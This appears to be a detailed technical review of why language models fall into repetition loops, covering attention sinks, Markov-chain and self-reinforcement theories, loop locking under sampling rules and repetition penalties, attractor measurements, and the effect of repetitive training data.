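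In these experiments, RoPE does not seem to create the sink, although Kiya and colleagues changed only the first token's key and so can't rule out every contribution. They instead trace the sink to a token whose attention output contains only its own value. This is very close to the mark that Yona and colleagues describe, so it supports the rest of the explanation. RoPE can still matter in a different way, by failing to make the copies distinguishable.

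Results from models with other position encodings support this. In GPT-2, position vectors give two copies of "poem" different values, so the limit argument does not apply. Gu and colleagues measured a sink score of 62% for the first token in GPT-2 XL on repeated tokens, compared with 77% on natural text. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that GPT-2 kept its sink, while Llama 2 and Bloom lost theirs. GPT-OSS also kept its sink, although it uses RoPE. Fu and colleagues attribute this to its learned softmax terms. GPT-OSS might therefore be less prone to drift, but they looked only at attention patterns and did not ask it to repeat a word.

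Peng and colleagues provide some evidence that extra first tokens harm prediction. They repeated the opening token of ordinary web texts up to eight times and measured how well models predicted the text that followed. When the first word was repeated without a start marker, the loss of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 3.32 to 3.66, so the correct tokens became about 29% less probable on average. Repeating the start marker raised the loss more, from 3.22 to 3.92. Eight copies are enough here because there are no earlier tokens for them to dilute. Some of the rise may arise simply because text with a repeated opening is unusual and hard to predict.

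### How much of the drift this explains

Copying should make another "poem" ever more likely, yet the model eventually stops repeating it. The limit result offers an explanation, because after a very long run the model's prediction approaches the one it would make after a single "poem" at the start of a text, and few texts that start with "poem" continue with a second one. Induction heads and other copying components can raise the probability of another "poem" over the first copies and still lose their influence later, once the copies become indistinguishable from an opening word.

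The same reasoning may explain why words of two or three tokens behaved differently in the measurements by Nasr and colleagues. If a word consists of tokens A and B, half the earlier tokens are A and half are B, however often the word repeats. A head that spreads its attention evenly therefore mixes two different values at every position, so neither token looks as if it had attended only to itself. Copying can then continue undisturbed. Yona and colleagues do not test this case, but testing it would be a good check on their account.

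The timing is harder to assess. In gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the probability of another copy collapsed after about 250 repetitions, while the open models needed 450 to 4,000 copies to form sinks. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the neurons of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to check whether or when it forms sinks. The missing experiment would record both the sink neurons' activation and the probability of another copy during a long run in one open model. If the probability fell just as the neurons became active, and stayed high when the patch suppressed them, the result would come close to settling whether these neurons cause the collapse.

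The account also has gaps that more data on the same models might not fill. For example, it doesn't explain why some words in LLaMA-2, such as "Another", "bit" and "dust", did not form sinks. The limit argument applies to these words too, so either their convergence is too slow to matter or the sink neurons need something besides an unmixed output.

The details also vary between models. Sink neurons appeared in all four that the team studied, but only in LLaMA-2 did first-layer heads avoid a token's own key, as described above. Peng and colleagues found that removing the start marker from Mistral-7B v0.3 reduced its sink score from 87% to 2%, so the sink in this model seems to depend on the marker itself and not the position. It is then unclear why a run of an ordinary word would resemble the start of a text, as Yona and colleagues report for an earlier Mistral version.

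A token can also become a sink without attending only to itself. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks that form in the middle layers of models from 11 families, where feed-forward parts push other tokens' vectors towards the direction of the main sink. Yona and colleagues also found that some sequences of non-identical tokens can trigger the same circuit as a long run.

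The reason the model outputs training data is still unknown, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has lost track of its instructions and is in effect at the start of a new document might well begin to write one. This would explain the change of subject, and perhaps why "book" sometimes led to passages from novels. It would not explain the word-for-word copying, because a model can start a new document without copying an existing one, as the open models almost always did.

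## Can a simple Markov chain explain loops?

Yona and colleagues argue that after a very long run of one word, a model predicts the next token almost as if that word were the whole text. Some theories of ordinary loops start from a similar simplification. They treat generation as a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. In a first-order chain over words, the state is the last word, so only that word affects what comes next.

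Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, used a Markov chain to study why generated text repeats itself. They attributed the repetition to language itself, because too many words lead to the same next word.

### Scoring repetition in a chain of words

The Markov chain has a vocabulary of n words and a matrix B, whose entry Bᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from word i to word j. If row i adds up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the text ends after word i. Most entries are zero. If ζ is the share of entries above zero, a word has ζn possible successors on average.

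Fu and colleagues define the average repetition probability as

R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here tr(B²ᵏ) is the sum, over all words, of the probability that the chain is back at its starting word after 2k steps. The exponent is 2k because a repetition requires going around a k-step loop twice. Dividing by (ζn)ᵏ accounts for the number of possible routes, since a chain with many routes is less likely to repeat one.

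Despite its name, R is not a probability and can exceed 1. It is also a rough measure. The sequence "the cat the dog the" returns to "the" after four steps and so adds to R, although no cycle has occurred twice.

Under greedy decoding, every word has exactly one successor, so ζn is 1. R is then infinite unless every path reaches the end of the text. This is correct for a first-order chain, because once a word recurs, everything that followed it must recur too.

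To find out what makes R large, Fu and colleagues derive several upper bounds. The one behind their explanation is

R ≤ ‖B²‖\* / minᵢ [ζn − ½ rowᵢ(B²) − ½ columnᵢ(B²)]

The numerator measures the overall size of B². The bound holds when ζn is large enough compared with the row and column sums. The column sum for word i adds the probabilities of reaching it in two steps from every starting word. It is a two-step version of inflow, the sum of the probabilities of moving to a word from every other word. High inflow makes the denominator small and the bound large.

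Inflow differs from frequency because it counts every preceding word equally, so a rare word can have high inflow if many other rare words nearly always lead to it. Fu and colleagues conclude that high inflow, rather than high frequency, causes repetition. This claim needs testing against real training data.

### Three words, two chains

Suppose the only words are "the", "cat" and "dog". In the first chain, each word leads to either of the others with probability 0.45, and the text ends with probability 0.1. The second chain is the same except that "cat" and "dog" each lead to "the" with probability 0.8 and to each other with probability 0.1. This raises the inflow of "the" from 0.9 to 1.6.

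Each word has two successors in both chains, so ζn is 2. In the first chain, every word has a 0.405 probability of returning to itself after two steps. In the second, the probability is 0.72 for "the" and 0.37 for the other two words. The first term of R therefore rises from 1.215/2 ≈ 0.61 to 1.46/2 = 0.73. With all its terms included, R rises from about 0.91 to 1.16.

The probability of actual repetition rises even more. Starting from "the", the first chain goes through the same two-word cycle twice in a row ("cat the cat the" or "dog the dog the") with probability 2 × 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.08, and the second does so with probability 2 × (0.45 × 0.8)² ≈ 0.26.

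However, higher inflow does not always raise R, because it raises only an upper bound on R. Suppose each of the three words has probability 0.3 of coming next, whatever the current word is. R is then about 0.37. If the probabilities are instead 0.8 for "the" and 0.05 for each of the others, the inflow of "the" rises from 0.6 to 1.6, and the chain usually repeats "the" once it reaches it, but R is still about 0.37. R doesn't reflect this repetition because it gives all starting words equal weight, however rarely the chain visits them.

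### What the inflow experiments support

Fu and colleagues built a first-order chain by counting words in Wikitext-103 and sampled from it at different temperatures. R rose together with their measures of repetition. This supports using R to measure repetition in such chains, but it does not test the theory on a transformer.

In translation experiments with transformers, sentences with more high-inflow pairs (a word and a high-inflow word that tends to follow it) contained more repetition. But longer sentences have more pairs of every kind and more chances to reuse a word, so length could explain part of this.

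Rebalanced encoding, their method for reducing repetition, is a better test because it changes the inflow. It merges high-inflow pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens before training. They measured the share of tokens in a text that belong to a two-token sequence that occurs more than once. For a language model trained on Wikitext-103, this share was 91.7% under greedy decoding, 36.8% with top-p sampling at p = 0.9, and 28.6% with merged pairs and ordinary sampling at a reduced temperature.

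Some of the last improvement may come from the counting, because merging "involved in" turns two tokens into one. Human readers saw very little difference. On a five-point scale where 5 means no repetition, they gave greedy text 3.34, top-p text 3.38 and text from the merged vocabulary 3.40. In one printed example, the model with merged pairs still wrote almost the same sentence about a battalion in Operation Iraqi Freedom four times, changing little more than the month.

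### The missing memory

Xu and colleagues object that language models condition on much more than the previous word. A first-order chain can't represent self-reinforcement, because its state does not include how often a phrase has occurred. In the second three-word chain, for example, the probability of going from "the" to "cat" and back is 0.36 in every cycle. In the "Answer is A" test by Yan and colleagues, repetition raised the probability of "A" by about 0.97, whereas it would have stayed constant in a fixed chain.

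The same objection applies to loops that models generate themselves. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports the logit gap that sampling must overcome to leave a greedy loop. The gap was larger in the sixth cycle than in the second for all 36 GPT-2 loops compared and for 35 of 37 Pythia-160M loops. In a fixed first-order chain, the gap would be the same in every cycle.

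The crater loop rules out a first-order chain even more simply, because "the" has to lead to both "southern" and "northern" in each cycle. Under greedy decoding, the chain would choose the same word both times. Under random sampling, if "southern" has probability p, "northern" has probability at most 1 − p, so the chance of getting both right in a cycle is at most a quarter. The chance of ten correct cycles in a row is below one in a million.

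Fu and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and extended their result to models whose probabilities change from step to step. They write the matrix at step k as B + Tₖ, where every entry of Tₖ is an independent random deviation with mean zero and variance δ² below 1/n. If R′ is the repetition score of the changing model, then for any a > 0

P(|R − R′| ≥ a) ≤ 3ζnδ² / (a² (ζn − 4)(ζn − 1))

For example, if each word has 10 successors and the deviations have a typical size of 0.005, the probability that R′ differs from R by 0.1 or more is at most about 0.14%.

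The extension answers the objection that real predictions depend on more than the last word, as long as the extra dependence acts like small random noise. Self-reinforcement doesn't act that way, because it repeatedly raises the probabilities of the same transitions. Its deviations are neither independent nor zero on average, and they can be very large. The 0.97 rise in the probability of "A" is almost 200 times the typical deviation in the example.

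The result also requires the squared entries in each column of B to add up to less than 1. Two words that each lead to "the" with probability 0.8 break this condition, since 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. The extension can therefore fail for high-inflow words, which Fu and colleagues say cause repetition.

### Larger states

A Markov chain can have memory if its states contain more than one word. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that any autoregressive model with a limited context window is exactly a Markov chain whose states are whole contexts. A context with one copy of a sentence and a context with ten copies are then different states, so the next token can have different probabilities in each. Self-reinforcement therefore rules out a first-order chain over words, but not Markov chains in general.

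The exact chain is too large to explain much. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's chain has about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that greedy decoding must end in a cycle if the program keeps discarding the oldest tokens. The number of contexts is finite, so one must eventually recur, and the same continuation follows. But the proof allows the first repeat to take as many steps as there are contexts, so it does not explain why the crater model started to loop within a few sentences.

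Some kinds of cycle don't require self-reinforcement. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence repeatedly, showing them only the latest version each time, which made the process a Markov chain. Some runs still settled into a small set of recurring sentences, while others kept producing new ones.

### Attention as a chain weighted by the context

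Instead of assuming a chain, Ildiz, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Self-Attention to Markov Models*, derive one from a single attention layer. They start with a base chain, in which πᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from token i to token j, and weight it by the tokens already in the context:

P(next token = j | context) = mⱼ πᵢⱼ / Σₖ mₖ πᵢₖ

Here i is the last token and mⱼ is token j's share of the context. If the base chain makes "cat" and "dog" equally likely after "the", and the context contains "cat" three times and "dog" once, then "cat" is three times as likely as "dog".

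The weighting follows from softmax. Without position information, every copy of "cat" gets the same attention score, so three copies together get three times the attention of one. The model samples the next token in proportion to this attention. Each token it generates joins the context, which makes the model more likely to choose that token again.

Mathematicians have long studied such reinforced processes, and *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) reviews many of them. The classic example is Pólya's urn, from which one draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The model of Ildiz and colleagues behaves like this urn when there are two tokens and the base chain always gives each probability ½. If the base chain instead favours one token, the model has a self-reinforcing bias.

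For that case, Ildiz and colleagues prove a collapse. Suppose the weaker token has base probability p < ½, whichever token came last. After t tokens, for large enough t, its expected share of the text is below

t^(−q), where q = 1 − p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.4, q is ⅓, so the limit is 10% after 1,000 tokens and 1% after a million. So a modest preference in the base chain is enough for one token to take over.

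The assumptions are strong. The model has one attention layer and no feed-forward part, and it can only generate tokens that are already in the prompt. The token vectors must be linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2 Small can't meet this condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and only 768 dimensions. Ildiz and colleagues extend the equation to models with position vectors, but they prove the collapse only for models with two tokens and no position vectors.

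The supporting experiment is a simulation with six tokens and random weights. Over 500 steps, one token came to dominate the output. When the researchers prohibited immediate repeats, two tokens dominated instead. They also show a GPT-2 answer that repeats one sentence about language and rules, but they don't measure whether GPT-2 follows their equation.

The theory's weights count tokens but ignore their order. If the context is n copies of "I love oranges." followed by "I love", and the base chain gives the four tokens equal probability, the weighted chain gives "oranges" a probability of n/(4n + 2). This is 0.17 after one copy and 0.24 after ten, and it never exceeds 0.25. Real models can give the tokens of a repeated sentence probabilities close to 1.

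An experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests why. When they stopped each token from attending to the one just before it, reinforcement became about ten times weaker. Trained models therefore seem to reinforce links between neighbouring tokens, as an induction circuit would, while the weighted chain reinforces only single tokens. The weighted chain does show how attention can make a choice reinforce itself, which Fu and colleagues' chain cannot.

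### Deep transformers and very long contexts

Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, argue that first-order chains return when the context is long enough. An attention head averages over earlier positions. If the text has stable statistics, its average over thousands of tokens hardly depends on which particular tokens occurred. The output of a head then approaches

γ V Σ Kᵀ Q x

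Here x is the current token's vector, Q, K and V are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and γ is a positive number. The earlier text matters only through the covariance matrix Σ, which measures how strongly each pair of vector entries varies together.

Xu and Fang extend this result to all the layers. The model's final vector approaches a fixed function of the current token, with an average squared error of at most a constant divided by the length of the text. More layers can make that function more complicated, but the next token still depends only on the current one. In this account, a loop is an attractor of the resulting chain, either a fixed point (a single repeated token) or a short cycle (a repeated phrase).

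The proof needs several conditions that trained models may not meet:

- The text must be stationary, so its statistics do not change from beginning to end. Attention sinks already make the first token an exception.
- The text must be strongly mixing, which means that distant parts are nearly independent of one another.
- The vectors in every layer must follow an elliptical distribution, a cloud that becomes symmetric in all directions after suitable stretching. Token vectors come from a finite list, so they can fit this only approximately.
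- The attention scores for a given query must have a variance of at most 1. Consider the invented induction head from earlier, which scores a match 4 higher than any other position. In a text made entirely of a ten-token cycle, its scores have a variance of 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.44, which is too high.

Xu and Fang acknowledge that real prompts may not be stationary and that they assumed the elliptical shape without deriving it. More seriously, exact loops violate the proof's conditions. The proof requires variation in every direction, but when one token repeats forever, its vectors do not vary. In a longer loop, the current place in the cycle determines every later token, however distant, so the text is not mixing. Text that sometimes leaves its loop can still be mixing, but the error bound grows as mixing slows, so the guarantee is weakest for the most persistent loops.

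The proof also has a gap in its last step, from the model's vector to the next token. It assumes that a small change in the vector causes only a small change in the output, but under greedy decoding, a tiny change can switch the chosen token when two tokens are almost tied. The problem may be fixable for ordinary sampling, because the probabilities change smoothly even though the sampled token does not.

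The experiments are all synthetic. Some used a single attention head with random weights and inputs drawn from an elliptical distribution, and its output came closer to the predicted direction as the context grew. Other experiments tested the theory's account of in-context learning on artificial regression problems. None used a trained language model or generated any text, so the link to loops is still only theoretical.

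Trained models also appear to be far from this limit at the lengths where loops usually begin. Olsson and colleagues found that predictions still improve between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, partly because models copy specific names. Letting the covariance change as copies accumulate might add self-reinforcement, but the text would then no longer be stationary.

A direct test would be to compare a model's next-token predictions on pairs of long texts that have similar overall statistics and the same final token but different wording. If Xu and Fang are right, the predictions should become more alike as the texts get longer.

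## When does a loop become impossible to leave?

In a Markov chain with fixed probabilities, a loop in which every token has probability p lasts about 1/(1 − p) tokens on average if the program samples from the full distribution. That is 100 tokens at p = 0.99, or seven cycles of the crater sentence, and 1,000 tokens at p = 0.999. The chance of still being in the loop after 3,000 tokens is practically zero at 0.99, 5% at 0.999 and 74% at 0.9999. Someone who stops the model after 3,000 tokens will therefore usually not see it leave the last of these loops, even though it could leave at any step.

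Self-reinforcement makes p rise as the loop continues. The chance of never leaving is then the infinite product p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …, which is above zero only if the gaps 1 − p₁, 1 − p₂, … have a finite sum. For that, p must approach 1 quickly enough. If the gaps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of the loop lasting m steps is 1/(m + 1), which falls to zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product approaches 1/2, so half of all such loops never end.

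A standard transformer can't meet this condition under full sampling. It rescales the stream vector just before the final matrix, which keeps every logit within a fixed range, so every token keeps some minimum probability however long the loop gets. The gaps therefore never shrink below a fixed size, and their sum is infinite. The model always leaves eventually, but it can take a very long time. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) measured the chance of leaving during the next cycle after 200 pasted copies. The median was about 10% in Llama-3.2-3B and about 0.016% in Qwen3-8B. If those rates stayed constant, the loops would last about 10 more cycles in the first model and 6,300 in the second.

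### How top-p sampling removes the exit

Most programs sample from only part of the distribution. Under top-p sampling at 0.95, a loop token whose probability reaches 0.95 becomes the only candidate. The model then cannot produce the end-of-text token, so only the length limit can stop the output.

Chen and Wang call a position in a loop locked when the decoding rule gives the next loop token a probability of exactly 1. Write q for the model's own probability of that token and r for the probability of its strongest rival. Leaving aside ties, the position is locked

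- under top-p sampling with a threshold above ½, if q is at least the threshold;
- under min-p sampling, which drops every token less than β times as probable as the top one, if r < βq;
- under greedy decoding, if q > r.

A loop is locked only if every position in the cycle is locked. Suppose each of the 14 tokens in the crater sentence has a probability of 0.96. Sampling from the full distribution completes the next cycle 56% of the time, and top-p sampling at 0.95 always completes it. If one token's probability falls to 0.94 and the next most likely token has 0.02, top-p sampling can choose either at that position. The model then has about a 2% chance of leaving the loop in each cycle and stays for about 48 cycles on average.

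Lowering the temperature can make a loop lock sooner. If the program applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p sampling at 0.9, a model probability of 0.823 guarantees a lock. If it applies the temperature afterwards, the threshold stays at 0.9. Popular programs apply them in different orders, so the same settings can lock a loop in one program but not in another.

### Measured locks

For any decoding rule, the chance that a loop with k copies continues for at least m more cycles is

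Q(k) × Q(k + 1) × … × Q(k + m − 1)

where Q(n) is the chance of completing one more cycle after n copies. As long as the model stays in the loop, the text is known in advance, so researchers can calculate every factor by having the model read the repeated text once. In a check with real sampling, Chen and Wang observed a survival rate of 0.789, and the formula gave 0.786.

The tests covered eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The texts were English and Chinese sentences and some handwritten dialogue, lists and code, each repeated up to 200 times. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the texts were locked throughout the last ten measured cycles, depending on the model. None were locked under full sampling. Half of the sentences had locked at every position after 5 to 71 copies.

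These percentages describe loops that the researchers extended by pasting in copies. Many would have ended earlier if the model had been sampling, and a lock that appears only after many copies matters little in practice if the model nearly always leaves the loop sooner. In Llama-3.1-8B, every tested text was locked by the end, but a loop starting from three copies had only an 11% chance on average of getting that far under top-p sampling. That chance was 70% in Qwen3-8B and 0.3% in Gemma-2-2B.

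Conversely, loops can run to the length limit without locking. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured output, such as tables and JSON, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The table shows how many outputs, out of 360, were still looping at the limit.

| Decoding rule | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' settings (temperature 0.6 with truncation) | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
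| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

Removing truncation ruled out strict locks, where the chance of leaving is zero, but prevented only a minority of these loops. Raising the temperature to 1 prevented many more. In outputs of this length, then, most of the looping happens because the chance of leaving is very small, and strict locks account for a smaller part.

### A penalty with a ceiling

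Repetition penalties can be used to test the lock condition because they change the loop token's logit by a known amount. A penalty that never subtracts more than D only raises the loop token probability at which a lock is certain. For top-p sampling at 0.9, that probability rises from 0.9 to 0.961 when D = 1 and to 0.9945 when D = 3. A penalty that keeps growing eventually makes it possible to leave the loop, provided that unused tokens keep some probability.

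DRY ("don't repeat yourself"), a widely used penalty, grows exponentially with the length of the matching text. To protect formatting, it starts counting again after every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. This limits the penalty on a loop that contains many such marks. With the default settings, DRY subtracts at most 4.3 from the logit if the longest stretch without a mark is six tokens, and at most 13.1 if it is eight.

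Chen and Wang inserted colons into the same sentences at different intervals and looked at loops that were locked without DRY. Adding DRY left 61% of these loops locked when there was a colon after every six tokens, but only 0.2% when there was one after every eight. With semicolons, which do not restart DRY's count, none of 2,843 loops stayed locked. This is strong evidence for the condition, because the content hardly changed and the locks disappeared once the maximum penalty exceeded the models' usual preference for the loop.

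### What calling a loop an attractor adds

A locked loop continues as long as nothing disturbs it. It is also an attractor if generation drifts into it from many different starting texts and returns to it after a small disturbance. Under greedy decoding, a loop can be locked without being an attractor, for example when changing a single token would end it permanently.

Testing whether a loop is an attractor requires a definition of "returning" to it. The context grows with every token, so a model never returns to exactly the same state, and researchers have to choose something that can recur, such as the last few hundred tokens or the next-token probabilities. They then have to start from different texts, disturb established loops by a measured amount, and compare the results with undisturbed runs. When a model samples from the full distribution, it always leaves a loop eventually, so the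 loop can only be a temporary attractor.

### Correlation dimension

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, took a less direct approach and measured how varied a model's predictions are over a whole text. At each token they recorded the logarithms of all the next-token probabilities as one long vector. Let C(ε) be the share of all pairs of these vectors that lie closer together than a distance ε. The correlation dimension is the exponent d in

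C(ε) ∝ εᵈ for small ε

If the vectors were spread evenly along a line, halving ε would halve the number of close pairs, so d would be 1. If they were spread evenly over a flat surface, halving ε would leave a quarter of the close pairs, so d would be 2. In a perfect loop with a cycle of n tokens and unchanging probabilities, about one pair in n is identical. These pairs count as close however small ε gets, so d is 0.

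Articles from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* had an average dimension of 6.27, while explicitly repetitive texts averaged 1.83. But a low value doesn't always mean that a text is looping. When Du and Tanaka-Ishii had GPT-4o write deliberately bad answers to general questions, the repetitive ones averaged 3.80 and the incoherent ones 3.96, compared with 5.04 for normal answers. They also describe the collapse into a low dimension as generally irreversible, based on an analogy with chaotic systems. The dimension can't confirm this, because it measures how narrow the text has become, not how hard it would be to escape a loop.

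Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, tracked the dimension during generation. Qwen3-4B-Base continued an encyclopedia article on Heidegger from its first 1,000 tokens. The average dimension fell as the text grew, and fell further at low temperatures, where exact loops were also more common. In one run it dropped sharply, while the share of distinct word pairs declined only after the repetition had become obvious.

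They also adjusted the temperature at every step to hold the entropy of the prediction constant. At a target of 1.0 (using natural logarithms), about 95% of the continuations still collapsed by their measure. None of these can have been locked. The program chose among at most 50 tokens with a top-p threshold of 0.9, so it had only one option when a token's probability reached 0.9. The entropy would then be at most about 0.71, which is below the target. Text can therefore become very narrow while more than one token remains available at every step.

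To test what keeps the text narrow, researchers changed the stored value vectors that attention heads read from earlier positions. They found directions along which these vectors changed unusually slowly from token to token, then weakened the vectors' components along those directions. At a temperature of 0.7, the share of continuations that did not collapse rose from 8% to 56%. Weakening the same number of random directions by the same amount helped less, which is good evidence that the slow directions contribute to the collapse.

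Their criterion for collapse is questionable, though. A continuation passes only if its dimension stays above 8, yet the encyclopedia articles in their earlier paper averaged about 6.3. The two papers may calculate the dimension over different ranges of ε, but if the two figures are comparable, ordinary human prose would count as collapsed. The 56% therefore measures variety more than escape from verbatim loops.

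### Attention inside a loop

*LoopGuard* offers an account of why a loop could be stable once it has formed. According to the paper, some attention heads lock onto a short stretch of recent, repeated text. Suppose the queries and keys repeat with every cycle of length n. With rotary position embedding, moving a pair of tokens forward by one cycle then changes neither their vectors nor the distance between them, so

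score(i + n, j + n) ≈ score(i, j)

If nearly all the attention stays on the repeated text, the heads produce almost the same output as they did one cycle earlier, and the model predicts the same token as it did then.

This argument explains how a loop can be consistent with itself, but not why a model would return to it after a disturbance. It assumes that the queries and keys already repeat. To establish stability, it also assumes that small disturbances shrink from one cycle to the next, which is what anyone calling the loop an attractor needs to show. It also predicts constant attention scores, so it does not explain why the probability of a loop token keeps rising over the early copies.

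The LoopGuard experiment is more informative. It used prompts designed to cause loops, such as requests to extract names from long news texts into a strict format, and ran two small models with greedy decoding for up to 2,500 tokens. Between 93.5% and 100% of runs without LoopGuard looped. When LoopGuard detects repetition, it deletes the repeated stretch from the stored keys and values but keeps the opening tokens and a thin sample of the rest. With LoopGuard, 1.3% to 2.7% of runs looped.

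Part of the drop may come from the definition, because a run counted as a loop only if it lasted at least 2,480 tokens, and outputs with LoopGuard averaged about 1,300 to 1,450. However, the outputs did become much more varied, and timing clearly mattered, since constant pruning still left 79.8% of runs looping. The researchers conclude that the repeated text in memory sustains the loop. That is plausible, but deleting earlier copies should help under almost any theory in which they promote later ones, whichever heads do the copying.

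LoopGuard intervened an average of 4.8 times per output, so the models evidently often began repeating themselves again after it removed the repeated text. This would be expected if loops act as attractors, but a prompt that easily causes loops could also have started a new one. Knowing how often the models returned to the same sentence would help distinguish these explanations.

### Disturbing a loop on purpose

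To test directly whether a model can leave a loop, researchers can add a measured disturbance and check whether it has a lasting effect. Kaplanski (2026) did this with GPT-4o-mini in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*. The program fed the model's output back to it for 30 rounds, and Kaplanski grouped the resulting texts into clusters by similarity. This is a different kind of loop, because the model did not have to repeat anything word for word.

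Adding about 40 tokens of fitting text was enough for half of the runs to end in a different cluster from an undisturbed run of the same prompt. But random sampling alone made two undisturbed runs end in different clusters about 35% of the time. After subtracting this baseline, the largest effect from adding up to 400 tokens was about 32 percentage points.

Kaplanski found that lasting escape was rarer than immediate movement and depended on how much of the history the model received. When it received only the last 12,000 characters, adding 400 tokens moved about 36% of runs out of their original cluster and kept them out until the end. When it received the whole history, this figure passed 50% at about 400 tokens and reached 75 to 80% at 1,500.

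The same design would work for verbatim loops. Researchers could let a model generate ten cycles, replace between one and 50 tokens, and record whether it was back in the same cycle 500 tokens later. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test, but they replaced the first two tokens of each loop at the start, before any copies had accumulated. If the model returned to the loop more often after the same disturbance as the number of copies grew, there would be good reason to call an established loop an attractor.

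### Paraphrases that alternate

The best evidence of recovery comes from repeated paraphrasing, where copies do not accumulate in the input. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The model normally saw only the latest version. Even so, each text tended to resemble the one from two rounds before. For example, GPT-4o-mini alternated between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" and a "protection".

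Wang and colleagues scored this tendency as 1 minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart, so an exact two-step cycle scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, which means many of the cycles were only approximate. The pattern persisted at higher temperatures, with randomly changing prompts, and when the researchers switched between four models. When they altered 5% of the text after every round, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonyms and to 0.62 with swapped words.

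The setup favoured repetition somewhat, because the researchers generated ten candidates per round and kept the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle. The recovery from edits is still impressive, and self-reinforcement through earlier copies can't explain it, since the model usually had no earlier copies to read. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cycle arises because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so the model can easily return to A. When they also showed the model the previous version and required the new text to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps.

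## Does repetition in the training data cause loops?

Whether a model gets stuck in a loop depends on the probabilities it gives to the loop's tokens, which it learned from text. Whole sentences almost never repeat immediately in that text, but names and phrases often recur. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that this ordinary repetition is the fundamental cause of repetitive output.

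### Training on more and less repetitive text

They measured how many of a text's two-token sequences, or pairs, repeat an earlier one:

repetition rate = 1 − (number of different pairs / number of all pairs)

"I love oranges. I love oranges." has eight tokens, which form seven adjacent pairs. Four of the pairs are distinct and the other three are repeats, so the repetition rate is 3/7, or 43%. Human text from Wikitext-103 averaged 3.56%.

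The team sorted the passages of a dataset by this rate and divided them into six parts with equal numbers of words. They trained a small GPT-2 on each part and had each model continue passages from the full test set with greedy decoding. They did this for Wikitext-103, a set of web pages, a set of legal texts and two sets of scientific papers. In all five datasets, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. The models' output was also more than ten times as repetitive as their training text.

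Passages sorted by repetition also differ in other ways. Highly repetitive passages are probably longer, more like lists, or about subjects with many fixed terms, and any of these could affect the output. Repetition in the data also doesn't fully explain the tenfold increase, because a model that only matched its data would repeat about 4% of its pairs. Greedy decoding and self-reinforcement are obvious possible explanations for the rest.

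Fine-tuning a larger model, Llama 2 7B, gave similar results. Its output rate was 47.79% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with a repetition rate of 5.54%, lowered this to 15.08%. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia sentences in the same format, with a repetition rate of 10.31%, raised it to 54.10%. A mixture of the two had a repetition rate of 9.67%, almost as high as the Wikipedia sentences alone, but produced an output rate of 41.63%, 12 points lower than theirs. Something other than the data's repetition rate must account for much of that difference.

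In Meta's OPT family, larger models repeated themselves less. The repetition rate fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and more slowly after that, and it was still high at 66 billion.

### Hiding repeated words during training

To test for causation, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on complete datasets but often prevented it from attending to repeated words. For each word pair that occurred more than once in a passage, they hid all its occurrences from attention with probability 0.6, deciding separately for each layer. The model still had to predict the repeated words. As a control, they hid an equal number of random tokens. They hid nothing during generation, when each model continued 32-token prompts for 128 tokens.

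| Training | Wikitext-103: repetition rate | Wikitext-103: perplexity | Web pages: repetition rate | Web pages: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.05% | 21.98 | 73.96% | 80.37 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.33% | 23.50 | 63.43% | 91.75 |
| Repeated pairs hidden | 9.78% | 28.26 | 25.24% | 107.02 |

Hiding repeated token pairs during training reduced repetition far more than hiding random tokens. Longer repeats also became rare, with the share of repeated four-token sequences on Wikitext-103 falling from 32.64% to 2.14%. Fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 in the same way lowered its repetition rate from 54.26% to 11.36%.

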